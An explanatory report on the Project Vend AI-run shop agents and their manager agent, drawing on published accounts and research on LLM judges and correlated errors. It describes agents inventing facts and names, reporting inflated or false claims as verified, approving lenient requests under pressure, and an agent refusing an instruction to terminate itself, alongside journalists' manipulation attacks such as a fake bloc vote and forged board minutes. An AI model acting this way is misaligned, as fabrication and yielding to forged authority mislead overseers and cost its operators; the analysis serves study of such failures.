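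An invented fact is a statement about the past or present that somebody can check against a record. For example, when Claudius told customers in phase one to pay into a Venmo account, somebody could check whether the account existed. Nobody can check a forecast that way, because the sales haven't happened yet, but a manager can ask what it is based on. A forecast of $500 a month has some support if the shop knows what it would pay, what it would charge and roughly how many people would buy. Inflated language, such as calling a refrigerator and some baskets an empire, may make no definite claim, but it can still hide how little an agent knows or make a short delay look like a disaster.

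### The gym memberships

Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report includes a short exchange about a forecast. The report does not name the shop, but the description fits the one at Anthropic. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent told the CEO agent that it was already researching a partnership with a gym, that the idea "could generate $500+ monthly recurring with zero risk", and that a proposal would follow within two hours.

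The CEO agent repeated the $500 figure and the "zero risk" claim, left out the word "could", and said that together they equalled an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". It added a claim that the operations agent had not made in the published excerpt, that the same model would work for several other premium services. It then told the operations agent to go ahead "with empire precision".

Nothing in the excerpt supports the $500. The operations agent listed the bulk price of day passes and whether a company discount existed as things to find out, so it apparently made the forecast before it knew what the passes would cost. It also didn't say how many people wanted one. The message doesn't make clear whether the $500 was revenue or profit, and the CEO agent didn't ask. If a pass cost the shop $10 and sold for $20, the shop would have to sell 25 a month for $500 in revenue, or 50 a month for $500 in profit.

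The "zero risk" claim may have had slightly more basis. The list also mentioned something "customer-funded", which could mean customers would pay before the shop bought any passes. The shop then wouldn't be left with unsold passes, though it would still have to deal with refunds if the gym changed its terms or turned somebody away.

In the CEO agent's defence, it had approved only some research, which takes few resources, and no purchase. It may have looked at the finished proposal more critically, but Andon Labs does not report what happened next. Still, the CEO agent could have attached a condition to its approval, such as a price and a list of interested customers. In the excerpt, it offered only praise. The forecast was also modest for a transformation. At $500 a month, the gym passes would have brought in $1,500 a quarter, a tenth of the target Seymour Cash set for Claudius at Anthropic.

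### The revenue message

In the message that set this target, the manager understated the remaining gap by $63.55. It may have subtracted incorrectly, as language models sometimes do without a calculator. But the figures could also come from different times. The stated gap would be correct for revenue of $2,712.75 instead of the $2,649.20 in the message, so each figure could have been right when the manager looked it up if the shop had sold another $63.55 of goods between the two readings. The 17.7% progress in the same message matches the lower revenue figure.

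Under either explanation, the message was inconsistent, but it was not a fabrication like the Venmo account. Anthropic did not comment on the mismatch or publish a reply from Claudius, so it is unclear whether either agent noticed.

### "Eternal transcendence"

The manager's daytime message was mostly about the business, but at night the two agents sometimes drifted off topic. Anthropic reported that staff would wake up to find the agents had been talking for hours about "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, the manager announces an "ultimate final achievement", claiming that the business had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. In sales, a pipeline is the set of deals a business hopes to close.

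The $527 may well have been real. It is not far above the $408.75 that the manager had reported for a good day, and a record of payments would confirm or refute it. But no shop can have an infinite pipeline, and the four continents are hard to explain because Anthropic's machines were on only two. The agents might have meant suppliers or possible customers elsewhere, but the excerpt mentions none.

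Claudius did not question any of this. It called the message perfect and listed its claims as "completion metrics", with the running time, the $527, the infinite pipeline and the four continents, and added that it had 27 notes on the journey. Listing "infinite" next to a dollar amount and a duration made it look like another measurement.

In the gym exchange, the subordinate made the grand claim first and the CEO agent enlarged it. Here the manager's message comes first and Claudius repeats it. The manager still may not have started it, because the excerpt begins late in a long conversation. Claudius also attributes two phrases to the manager that are not in the published part of the manager's message, so Anthropic probably shortened it.

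The 27 notes may have mattered more than the wording, because they could outlast the conversation. An agent that later reads a note about four continents can't easily tell that it was written on a night when the agents were congratulating each other. Anthropic does not say whether the agents used these notes in a business decision. The known cost was smaller. Backlund complained to Latent Space that the agents spent the night using up tokens, the units of text that a model is billed for. Anthropic eventually curbed the habit with firmer prompts.

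### The "nuclear payment crisis"

A CEO agent's language could also become extreme without another agent in the conversation. Andon Labs published part of the CEO agent's reasoning, the text it produced while deciding what to do, from the evening when slow responses from Andon's staff delayed refunds. In it, the agent describes a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its customer operations.

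The agent had a real problem. In its reasoning, it mentioned a blocked task and more than 30 minutes without an answer from the staff, and customers were waiting for their money. But it then described the lack of response as "VERIFIED permanent". Half an hour of silence at about seven in the evening does not show that nobody will ever answer. The inflated language had now led to a false statement about the business, and the agent had marked that statement as checked.

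The CEO agent wrote many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs called practically meaningless. A sensible manager would have told the customers that their refunds were waiting for a human, then tried the staff again later. Andon Labs warned that this kind of escalation raises the risk of serious misunderstandings and, in extreme cases, creates such urgency that agents stop using their tools efficiently. It also reported seeing no agent act on the talk of empires and nuclear authority by trying to seize power.

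Agents in the simulated shop had behaved similarly before they had a manager. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast episode, Petersson recalled a Claude model that decided to close its failing business. The simulation had no way to close it and kept charging a daily fee. The model concluded that someone was committing a cybercrime and wrote to the FBI several times. Backlund remembered another agent preparing an "ultimate thermonuclear small claims court" filing against a supplier. Google's Gemini models tended to get gloomy when they failed, so the grandiose style may be partly specific to Claude.

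Those agents still received some outside prompting, because the software sent a standard reminder to continue the mission whenever one of them went a turn without using a tool. Petersson accepted that this repetition might have created a "weird dynamic". A second agent that always answers with enthusiasm could have a similar effect, and unlike the standard reminder, its replies would change with the mood of the conversation.

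### How the language grew

Andon Labs found that grandiose language seemed to grow over time, as models read and answered their own messages or those of other models. Each reply is based partly on the messages before it, so if one agent answers "excellent" with "extraordinary", the other may respond with an even stronger word. After a few hours, the language can keep getting stronger even if nothing new has happened.

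The exaggeration was often worst between agents. In the shop with the CEO agent, messages between agents were consistently longer and less professional than messages to customers. Andon Labs gave no counts, so we don't know how large the difference was. The messages also had different purposes, and an agent might write more formally to customers even if its conversations with other agents never escalated. The comparison does suggest that the agents could be discussing an empire with each other while customers received ordinary replies about drinks.

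Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs had also grouped its logged messages by meaning. It converted them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then labeled each cluster of similar messages. One cluster got labels along the lines of "religious", "existential" and "transcendence".

The agents must therefore have written enough similar messages of this kind for the software to group them separately. Petersson did not say how many there were or what share the manager wrote. The method also doesn't help identify false claims, because it groups messages by topic. A true sales figure and an invented one would probably land in the same cluster.

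### The "spiritual bliss" tests

Anthropic had seen Claude models drift into this kind of talk in its own tests, and its report on phase two notes the resemblance. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a long document on safety and behaviour published with the models in May 2025, describes the tests. Researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions beyond a sentence like "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emojis or blank messages.

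Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. It counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them and "eternal" in 99.5%, with averages of about 96 and 54 uses per conversation, respectively. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

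Unlike Claudius and the manager, the copies in these tests had no job. To check for harmful behaviour, Anthropic also ran tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, which is closer to the shop's situation. The model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of those conversations, so having a task made it much less common but did not prevent it.

A rate of 13% could still produce frequent trouble in a conversation that lasts all night. Suppose every stretch of 50 turns carried the same independent chance of 13%. The chance of reaching the state at least once in 500 turns would then be

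1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The real chance surely varied, and the 13% comes from artificial tests of Opus 4, whereas the shop used Sonnet models. But the calculation shows how people who leave two agents running every night could often see a behavior that looks fairly rare in short tests.

Anthropic also gave the two copies of Opus 4 a way to end the conversation. The copies used it after about seven turns on average, once they had talked about consciousness and thanked each other, and usually before the spiritual part. Nobody has said whether Claudius and the manager could end their conversations the same way. If they couldn't, a limit on the number of messages might have prevented much of the night-time talk.

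Later models behaved differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), describes a repeat of the open-ended test on seven models, with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. It gives the most common topic for several of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
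| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity, roughly whether the model is putting on a show | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, whereas earlier models' conversations often ended in bliss or emojis. *Section 5* also lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests. The 90 to 100% from 2025 covered every conversation that turned to consciousness or the model's own existence, so these shares are not comparable with it. That is presumably why Opus 4 now appears with only 35%.

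Sonnet 4 has the highest share for consciousness in the table, and the shop used it for the first part of phase two. Its replacement, Sonnet 4.5, was not among the seven models. The shop may have given the manager's job to a model that was unusually prone to such conversations. A model that no longer talks about eternity can still accept a forecast of $500 a month without asking the price of a gym pass, and the open-ended tests did not measure that kind of mistake.

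### Did the manager ever catch an invention?

Catching an invented fact usually takes independent knowledge, and even then a correction may not work. Lewis-Kraus reports that in phase one, Backlund told Claudius it had imagined a phone call to Andon's main office, because Andon had no main office. Claudius responded by claiming it had visited the Simpsons' address.

Andon Labs saw the same pattern in agents that ran on other companies' models. One agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to have a script that filled shopping carts on Amazon. When Backlund asked about the script, the agent described how the script logged in, then gave the script's name and a list of its inputs. After he threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, the agent promised to stop using the script but did not admit that the script didn't exist.

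Another agent, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing and finance team reviewed every price change. When he asked who was on the team, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, but gave four names anyway. The invented team included a compliance officer, and the agent claimed that at least two members checked each change. A manager who trusted that answer would have believed the shop already had careful oversight.

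Andon Labs mentions no manager in either case. Backlund and Petersson could tell that the claims were false because they had built the system. Seymour Cash, the manager, could have done the same by comparing Claudius's reports with a list of Claudius's tools, the payment records and the names of everyone involved, if it had access to them. Nobody has published what the manager could look up.

A manager has one advantage over Claudius because it has not seen the whole conversation with the customer. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks of one or two messages, but always came to believe a false story that somebody built up over ten or more. A second agent that saw only the final request might find it absurd. The manager loses this advantage if Claudius passes the story on as fact, because it then receives the story from a colleague in a single confident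 message. In the video that Learning Library transcribed, project staff admit that they had misjudged how bad the agents were "at spotting what was weird".

No published example shows the manager correcting a false claim, but it may have done so. The published excerpts are interesting ones, and a routine correction, such as telling Claudius that a delivery had arrived on Tuesday, not Monday, would make a dull example. The logs might also contain corrections that nobody has found. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs was probably missing some things in them, and Andon's oversight agents often lacked the context to tell whether a statement was true.

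The lack of any reported correction is still weak evidence against the manager. Anthropic credited the manager with denying over 100 lenient requests, and would have had good reason to mention it catching a striking fabrication by Claudius. Andon Labs could get much better evidence by mixing false statements, such as a record of a sale that never happened, with true ones in Claudius's reports and counting how many of each the manager questioned, accepted or repeated. It has published no such test of the pair.

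## Could people talk the two agents out of their chain of command?

Yes, and they did so at least twice. At Anthropic, employees turned a vote on the new manager's name into an election, and Claudius announced that one of them was now its CEO. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, a reporter forged papers in which a board of directors suspended the manager's powers, and the manager accepted them. In both cases people told the agents something false about who was in charge, and did not have to break into the software.

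### The vote on the manager's name

Andon Labs had planned the manager but had not named it, so the company asked Claudius to hold a democratic vote among the staff. Petersson told Latent Space that the vote was "pure chaos", with hundreds of messages in the thread. One man proposed the name Jimmy Apples. He convinced Claudius that he was in touch with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that Cook had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for the name. Claudius credited the name with 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy. One of the podcast's hosts compared the trick to privilege escalation, the security term for an attack in which someone with ordinary access gains an administrator's powers.

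Anthropic describes a second bloc vote. An employee called Mihir suggested naming the agent "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without any evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO of the business.

Claudius could have defeated both blocs by counting only people who had voted in the thread themselves. Instead, it apparently added whatever totals people reported to it.

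The two accounts differ on how a vote about a name became a vote about a job. In Anthropic's version, Claudius seems to have confused the two by itself after the change to "Big Mihir". In Petersson's, the man argued that the vote was really about who should be CEO, recommended himself and got his friends to vote for him. Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take control back from the "imposter CEO" and give it to Seymour Cash, their existing choice for the role, while Petersson said that the man resigned the next day. Both could be true if he resigned when the overseers stepped in, but neither Anthropic nor Petersson mentions the other's ending. Anthropic's written account is probably the better guide to the details, because Petersson was speaking from memory and could not recall how the name Seymour Cash was finally chosen.

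It is also unclear whether Mihir ever had any power. Neither account describes him giving Claudius an order or Claudius obeying one. The real manager's position depended on a prompt, a tool for setting targets and a private channel to Claudius, and Claudius could not give Mihir any of these by declaring him the winner. The overseers controlled the software, so they could undo the election whatever Claudius believed. The danger was that Claudius might start asking Mihir to approve discounts, which would have let customers approve their own requests.

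Claudius was easy to confuse in this way partly because its instructions from Andon Labs, a customer's order and a customer's claim about an election all reached it as text in the same context window. Developers train models to give the standing instructions more weight, but a persistent customer can overcome that training. Anthropic's employees also persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, a choice a shop's owner would normally make.

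The vote tested only Claudius, since the manager had not yet taken up its post. The newsroom trial tested the two agents together.

### The newsroom without a manager

In late 2025, Anthropic let the Journal's reporters test Claudius in the setups from both phases. The first version had no manager and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, like the original shop. According to Wilkins's Futurism article, *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius started with $1,000 and took requests on Slack. At first a human had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 per order without approval. Its instructions closely match the prompt that Anthropic published after phase one.

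Claudius was firm at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the Journal opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, needed about 140 messages to talk Claudius into an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour event at which everything in the machine would be free. Claudius advertised it as an experiment in supply and demand "without price signals".

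The event was supposed to end after two hours. Another journalist then persuaded Claudius that charging for goods at any time was against Journal policy, and it set all prices to zero. Long had used patient argument, but her colleague invented a rule and attributed it to the Journal, which hosted the machine. Claudius treated a customer's description of the Journal's policies as binding and, as far as anyone has reported, could not look them up.

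Claudius also gave up its plan to sell only snacks. It ordered bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation it had refused. TechEBlog, a small technology blog, reports that Claudius also recommended stun guns and pepper spray. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, well over the $80 limit, so presumably a person approved that order. If so, the people supervising the trial were willing to let the shop lose money to see what Claudius would do.

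The size of the loss is uncertain. Joanna Stern's article in the Journal puts it at more than $1,000 for the first version. The OECD's AI incident database also gives more than $1,000 in its entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Wilkins reports that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt when the whole trial ended. Because the shop started with $1,000, a debt of that size would mean a loss of about $2,000. TechEBlog puts the loss at thousands of dollars. Nobody has published accounts for each version, so we can't compare the shop's losses with and without a manager.

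### The manager's first days in the newsroom

The second version, with Seymour Cash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed after a week. The manager was not there when the giveaways began, though Wilkins's account could suggest that it was, because it tells the two versions as one story and says the manager "eventually stepped in".

The manager started well. It reported that it had stopped the free promotion and would wait for sales and monitor revenue. For a time, Claudius turned down the journalists' requests for lower prices. Ending the promotion is the clearest published case of the manager reversing a bad decision by Claudius, but it was an easy one. The manager only had to notice that a shop cannot make a profit when everything is free, and no customer had yet given it a reason to think otherwise.

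### The forged board papers

According to TechEBlog, Long then gave a reason in a PDF she made on company letterhead. It declared the vending operation a public-benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) meant to bring joy and enthusiasm into the office. She also wrote minutes of a board meeting that never took place, naming people from the Slack channel as the directors. In the minutes, the board suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and ordered a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities".

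The manager had been instructed to prioritize profit, but the first fake document gave the company another purpose. The board minutes removed the requirement that the manager approve financial decisions. Even if the first document had been genuine, it would not have justified free snacks, because a Delaware public-benefit corporation is still a for-profit company. The order to stop charging came only from the invented board.

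Long gave the papers to Claudius, which passed them on to the manager. Wilkins writes that the manager "put up a bit of a fight", and TechEBlog describes an argument between the two agents. According to Stern, the manager talked the matter over with Claudius and then accepted the board's decision. Claudius made everything free again.

This happened without Claudius disobeying. Like the obedient operations agents Andon Labs had observed over the summer, Claudius took the papers to its manager, and the price changed after the manager consented. An overseer who searched the messages only for disobedience would have found nothing wrong.

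### What could the manager have checked?

A real board can suspend a chief executive, so the manager could not ignore every document that limited its powers. It had to find out whether this board existed. A human executive who received minutes like these from a subordinate would probably call the chair or the company's lawyer before giving up the job.

Asking the directors would not have helped the manager, because their names came from the same forged minutes and they were journalists who stood to get free snacks. A useful check had to rely on something Long did not control, such as a list in the manager's own instructions of the people who could change its powers, or a message to Andon Labs. No published account says whether the newsroom's manager could message human staff, as the manager in Anthropic's shops could, and none reports that it asked anyone outside the conversation.

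Without such a source, the manager could judge the papers only by how plausible they looked and what Claudius told it about them. The manager was there because customers could talk Claudius into things, yet its evidence about its own authority now came through Claudius. Long only had to persuade Claudius to pass the papers on. The two agents then discussed the matter, though neither knew who really owned the business.

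By accepting the minutes, the manager also lost its grounds for any later objection. If the board had suspended the manager's authority, the manager had no power to refuse to make the goods free. Unlike any ordinary discount, this single mistake about who was in charge disabled the control on every price at once.

Andon Labs and Anthropic could still have overruled everyone, as the overseers did after the election at Anthropic. In the newsroom they had a reason to wait, because the trial was meant to find out what hostile customers could do. But if nobody intervenes, the manager can lose its authority by failing to recognise a forgery.

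### How far can the two versions be compared?

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Manager | None | Seymour Cash |
| At first | Refused to order a PlayStation 5 | Ended the free promotion and refused price cuts |
| What changed its course | About 140 messages from one reporter, then an invented company policy | A forged company document and forged board minutes |
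| Final prices | Zero | Zero |

The second version may have been harder to exploit, because Long resorted to forged documents against it, while persuasion and a made-up policy had been enough against the first. But it's not clear that exploiting the second took more effort. Anyone can produce an official-looking PDF with an AI model in a few minutes, which is probably less work than 140 messages.

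Even if the second version was stronger, the manager may not be the reason. The Journal ran only the old model alone and the new model with a manager. To separate the manager's effect from the new model's, it would also have needed to run the old model with a manager and the new model alone. If Sonnet 4.5 would have refused the same price cuts without a manager, Seymour Cash contributed little to those refusals. The phase two setup also had better tools and firmer procedures, which may have helped Claudius keep to its prices.

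The journalists were also more experienced by the second version. They had spent a week finding out what worked, and Long knew that Claudius would accept surprising claims about the business. A group new to Claudius might have taken longer to defeat it, or might never have thought of a board. The difference between the two versions might therefore have looked larger if the Journal had tested the one with the manager first.

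Each version also ran only once. If Wilkins is right that the trial ended after three weeks, the manager had at most about two of them. A single collapse proves that the arrangement could fail, but says little about how often it would. A newsroom full of people who are trying to break a shop will also find rare weaknesses quickly. Suppose the agents resisted 97% of all attempts, and each of 70 journalists made one independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

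1 − 0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 88%

Nobody has published how many attempts the journalists made or how many the agents turned down. The manager may have resisted dozens of tricks before it accepted Long's papers. The number of refusals matters less than usual here, though, because one successful attempt made everything in the shop free.

Anthropic's Logan Graham called the result "enormous progress". That is defensible because the shop had got better at refusing ordinary requests, but it is harder to defend for the chain of command, which failed under the first serious attack on it that anyone has described.

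### Full context windows and missing guardrails

Anthropic and Andon Labs told the Journal that Claudius may have behaved as it did because its context window filled up, Stern reports. As instructions, conversations and old business accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and limits. Backlund similarly told Latent Space that the main lesson from the simulated shop was that models broke down when their context windows were very full. He added that AI companies were not really training models for such long contexts at the time.

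This fits the first version fairly well. A single agent was dealing with dozens of journalists, and one of them, Long, sent it repeated messages on the same theme. If the newsroom's shop, like the simulated one, kept only the most recent text, some of Claudius's early refusals could have dropped out of its context window while Long was still arguing. Its standing instructions would normally have stayed, but they would have been a small part of a window otherwise filled with journalists' requests for free things.

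A full context window explains the board papers less well. It can make an agent lose track of earlier information, but there is no sign that the manager ever had information about who its superiors were. An agent that had just started work, with a nearly empty window, might also have accepted the two forged documents. If the newsroom's second version had the separate branches of Claudius, they should also have kept the windows less crowded.

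Petersson has suggested that the agents' own conversation could fill the context window. He told Latent Space that after Claudius and the manager talk for a few hours, the context contains mostly their messages to each other and little from outside. In the newsroom, that would mean that the longer the two discussed the papers, the more of the manager's information came from Claudius and itself. Nobody has published the length of that discussion, so it is unclear whether it was long enough to have this effect.

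Andon Labs could test the explanation by giving the same papers to a newly started pair of agents and to a pair that had been trading for a week. If both pairs accepted the papers equally often, the full context window would not be the cause. Andon Labs has not published such a test.

Graham also told the Journal that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic offers to the public. Stronger guardrails might well have stopped Claudius from recommending stun guns. They seem less likely to have stopped the board papers from working, because giving away crisps is not dangerous and the papers contained nothing that a filter for harmful requests would usually look for. To catch them, a filter would have needed to know that the Journal's vending machine had no board.

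### A forged letter that failed

A different Andon Labs agent, Vendo, resisted a similar forgery in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested Vendo, which was supposed to buy supplies for a conference in Arizona. One editor had Claude write a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it.

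But Vendo may not have recognised the forgery. It had already refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and Petersson's relieved comment was about how hard it had been to get illegal goods. If the letter asked for illegal goods, Vendo could have refused for that reason, whoever had signed it. Long, by contrast, had asked for free snacks, which the agents were allowed to supply. Lichtenberg doesn't say which model Vendo ran on or whether it had a manager.

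Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Claudius had accepted a human boss far too easily in the vote at Anthropic, so this refusal looks like an improvement if the employee had no right to give the order. But Andon Labs does have that right, and an agent that refuses everyone would also refuse its operators. Lichtenberg does not report that anyone at Andon Labs gave Vendo the same instruction.

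## Why did the manager end up agreeing with the shopkeeper?

According to Backlund, the manager was strict until Claudius described a customer's difficult situation, and then it would make an exception. As the two agents kept talking, he told Latent Space, their views would eventually converge.

Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has published a full negotiation of this kind, so Backlund's summary, given from memory in 2026, is the best record of one. It is consistent with the manager approving about eight lenient requests for each one it denied. The summary doesn't make clear whether the manager was strict at the start of each conversation or only in its first weeks. His examples suggest the first, but both could be true.

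The arrangement also favoured Claudius. After a refusal, Claudius could ask again with another detail about the customer, but an approval settled the matter, so it had to persuade the manager only once. Neither of the manager's two published rules limited how often Claudius could ask.

### Claudius did not disobey

In the shop with a CEO agent, Andon Labs saw no sign that subordinates ignored the CEO, which is another way a manager can fail. It called the power dynamics between agents there "surprisingly stable". This was probably the shop at Anthropic and, if so, the manager's refusals stood until the manager itself reversed them.

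Andon Labs could have missed some cases where Claudius quietly bypassed the CEO. Its oversight agents read only short stretches of messages, and a store credit that Claudius granted without asking might look like ordinary business. Claudius had also offered someone a job as security officer before it mentioned the CEO's approval. But open defiance would have been easy to see on Slack, and Claudius had little reason to defy the CEO when it could usually persuade it.

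### Were the two agents too alike?

Anthropic wrote that the manager shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", which it thought made sense because both ran on the same underlying model. If the shared model was the cause, the manager would probably have missed what Claudius missed even with all the facts, and a manager built on another company's model would probably have caught more.

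A shared blind spot explains the onion contract well, because neither agent noticed that the shop was taking on an unlimited price risk. It explains the negotiated exceptions less well, because a blind spot would have kept the manager from objecting. In Backlund's account, the manager saw the problem with a discount and refused it, then agreed to it.

Experiments outside Project Vend show that language models share many mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, measuring how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average pair matched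 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Having the same developer raised the match rate by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where a pair matched about five points more often when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. A good model from another company would therefore have shared many of Claudius's errors too. The researchers did not pair a model with a second copy of itself under a different prompt, which was the shop's arrangement and would presumably produce even more agreement. Most of their data came from exam questions, but they also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated job applicants, a task closer to the manager's because it calls for judgement.

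Shared mistakes matter for supervision because a judge that would make the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how alike each judge and each answering model were with a formula that corrects for chance:

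similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is necessary because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right. All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, but the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

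Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves the work it checks. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and defined the gain as follows:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more readily it accepted wrong answers from itself or from models in its own family. The researchers suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers.

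The same formula limits how much Seymour Cash could have helped as a checker. A request for leniency counts as sound here if the shop should have granted it. The manager approved about 89 of every 100 requests, so it could have removed at most 11 unsound ones. If 60 of the 100 were sound, the sound share would have risen from 60% of all requests to at most 67% of approved ones (60 ÷ 89). The largest possible gain is 11 percentage points, which requires exactly 89 sound requests and no mistakes by the manager. The calculation leaves out any requests that Claudius never made because it expected a refusal.

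Models may also prefer work that resembles their own. In the experiment closest to the shop's setting, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored how well service agents had handled simulated customer complaints. Each model favoured agents from its own family most, with GPT-5 showing the weakest preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and knowing who had written the answer did not explain the difference. In both experiments, the judges assessed finished work and nobody pleaded with them.

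The true preference may be smaller than such figures. A judge that can't solve a problem is unsure about everyone's answer, and its guesses can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reanalyses four well-known experiments. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Similarly, the manager may have approved some difficult requests because it was unsure about them, rather than because it especially trusted the shopkeeper.

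*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check advanced mathematics, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the shop used early in phase two. Sonnet 4 was a fairly weak checker and could not find the errors of the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models, including Sonnet 4 itself, found Sonnet 4's errors easier to spot than GPT-5's or Gemini's. This is evidence against Sonnet 4 being especially bad at finding its own mistakes, at least in mathematics, and suggests that a stronger manager might have helped more than one that was merely a different model.

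A different manager could have erred by being too strict instead. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Every reviewer accepted correct code at a rate at most 15 percentage points higher than wrong code.

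If the shop's requests were like this code, an OpenAI model as manager would have refused far more of them without being much better at telling good requests from bad ones. The shop might still have made more money, because refusing a reasonable discount loses some goodwill and perhaps a sale, while an agent that agrees too easily can promise a customer $50,000 of credit. Code review is quite different from managing a shop, though, and the reviewers had only limited information about what each request had meant.

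### Did training to be helpful outweigh the prompt?

Anthropic suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. Petersson applied this idea to the manager, telling Latent Space that "deep down they are still helpful assistants", however hard Andon Labs prompted them to be something else. On this view, a manager built on any company's assistant model would have softened too.

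Training of this kind would explain why the agents' mistakes were so often generous. Shared blind spots alone would not, because the two agents could just as well have agreed to overcharge everyone. The manager cut back on discounts but allowed more refunds and credits, so it was still generous in other ways.

Andon Labs saw its shop agents try hard to please people. In the shop with the $1 "Happy Hour", a customer had asked the agent to rate people's trustworthiness and business value in every message, and the agent seemed more interested in raising those scores than in making a profit. Another agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Both examples involve customers, but the manager heard mostly from Claudius, so sycophancy can explain its approvals only if a model will also give in to another agent.

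*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents often fail to agree on the right answer even when at least one of them starts with it. Two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. When the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, two copies of the same model failed to agree on the right answer in 62% to 63% of cases on a broad knowledge test, and a mixed pair failed in 55%. On common-sense questions, the copies failed in 82% and 86% of such cases, and the mixed pair in 80%.

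The mixed pair agreed on the right answer somewhat more often, but on both tests it was slightly less accurate overall than the better model working alone. The researchers had another model score how much each agent echoed the others. On the common-sense questions, agents with higher echo scores gave up correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90.

The manager's job is more like a second version of the experiment, in which a judge read the agents' discussion and chose one of their answers. When one of two agents started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, the judge chose wrongly in 36% to 46% of cases. Choosing between those two starting answers at random would have been wrong half the time, so the judge helped rather little.

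The researchers then tried eight prompts that told the judge how agreeable or independent to be, and the results barely changed. This only partly supports Petersson's doubt about prompting, because the judge always heard two sides and could not agree with one without rejecting the other. Seymour Cash heard only one side, so it could please everyone by approving. Andon Labs' prompt also told the manager what to value, which is different from telling it to be stubborn.

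The shop's history shows that prompts had some effect. The manager was strict at first under its existing prompt, and Anthropic later used firmer prompts to reduce both unwise discounts and night-time rambling. Helpfulness training was present from the first day, so it alone can't explain why the manager refused a discount and then allowed it a few messages later.

### Did the agents' own conversation change the manager?

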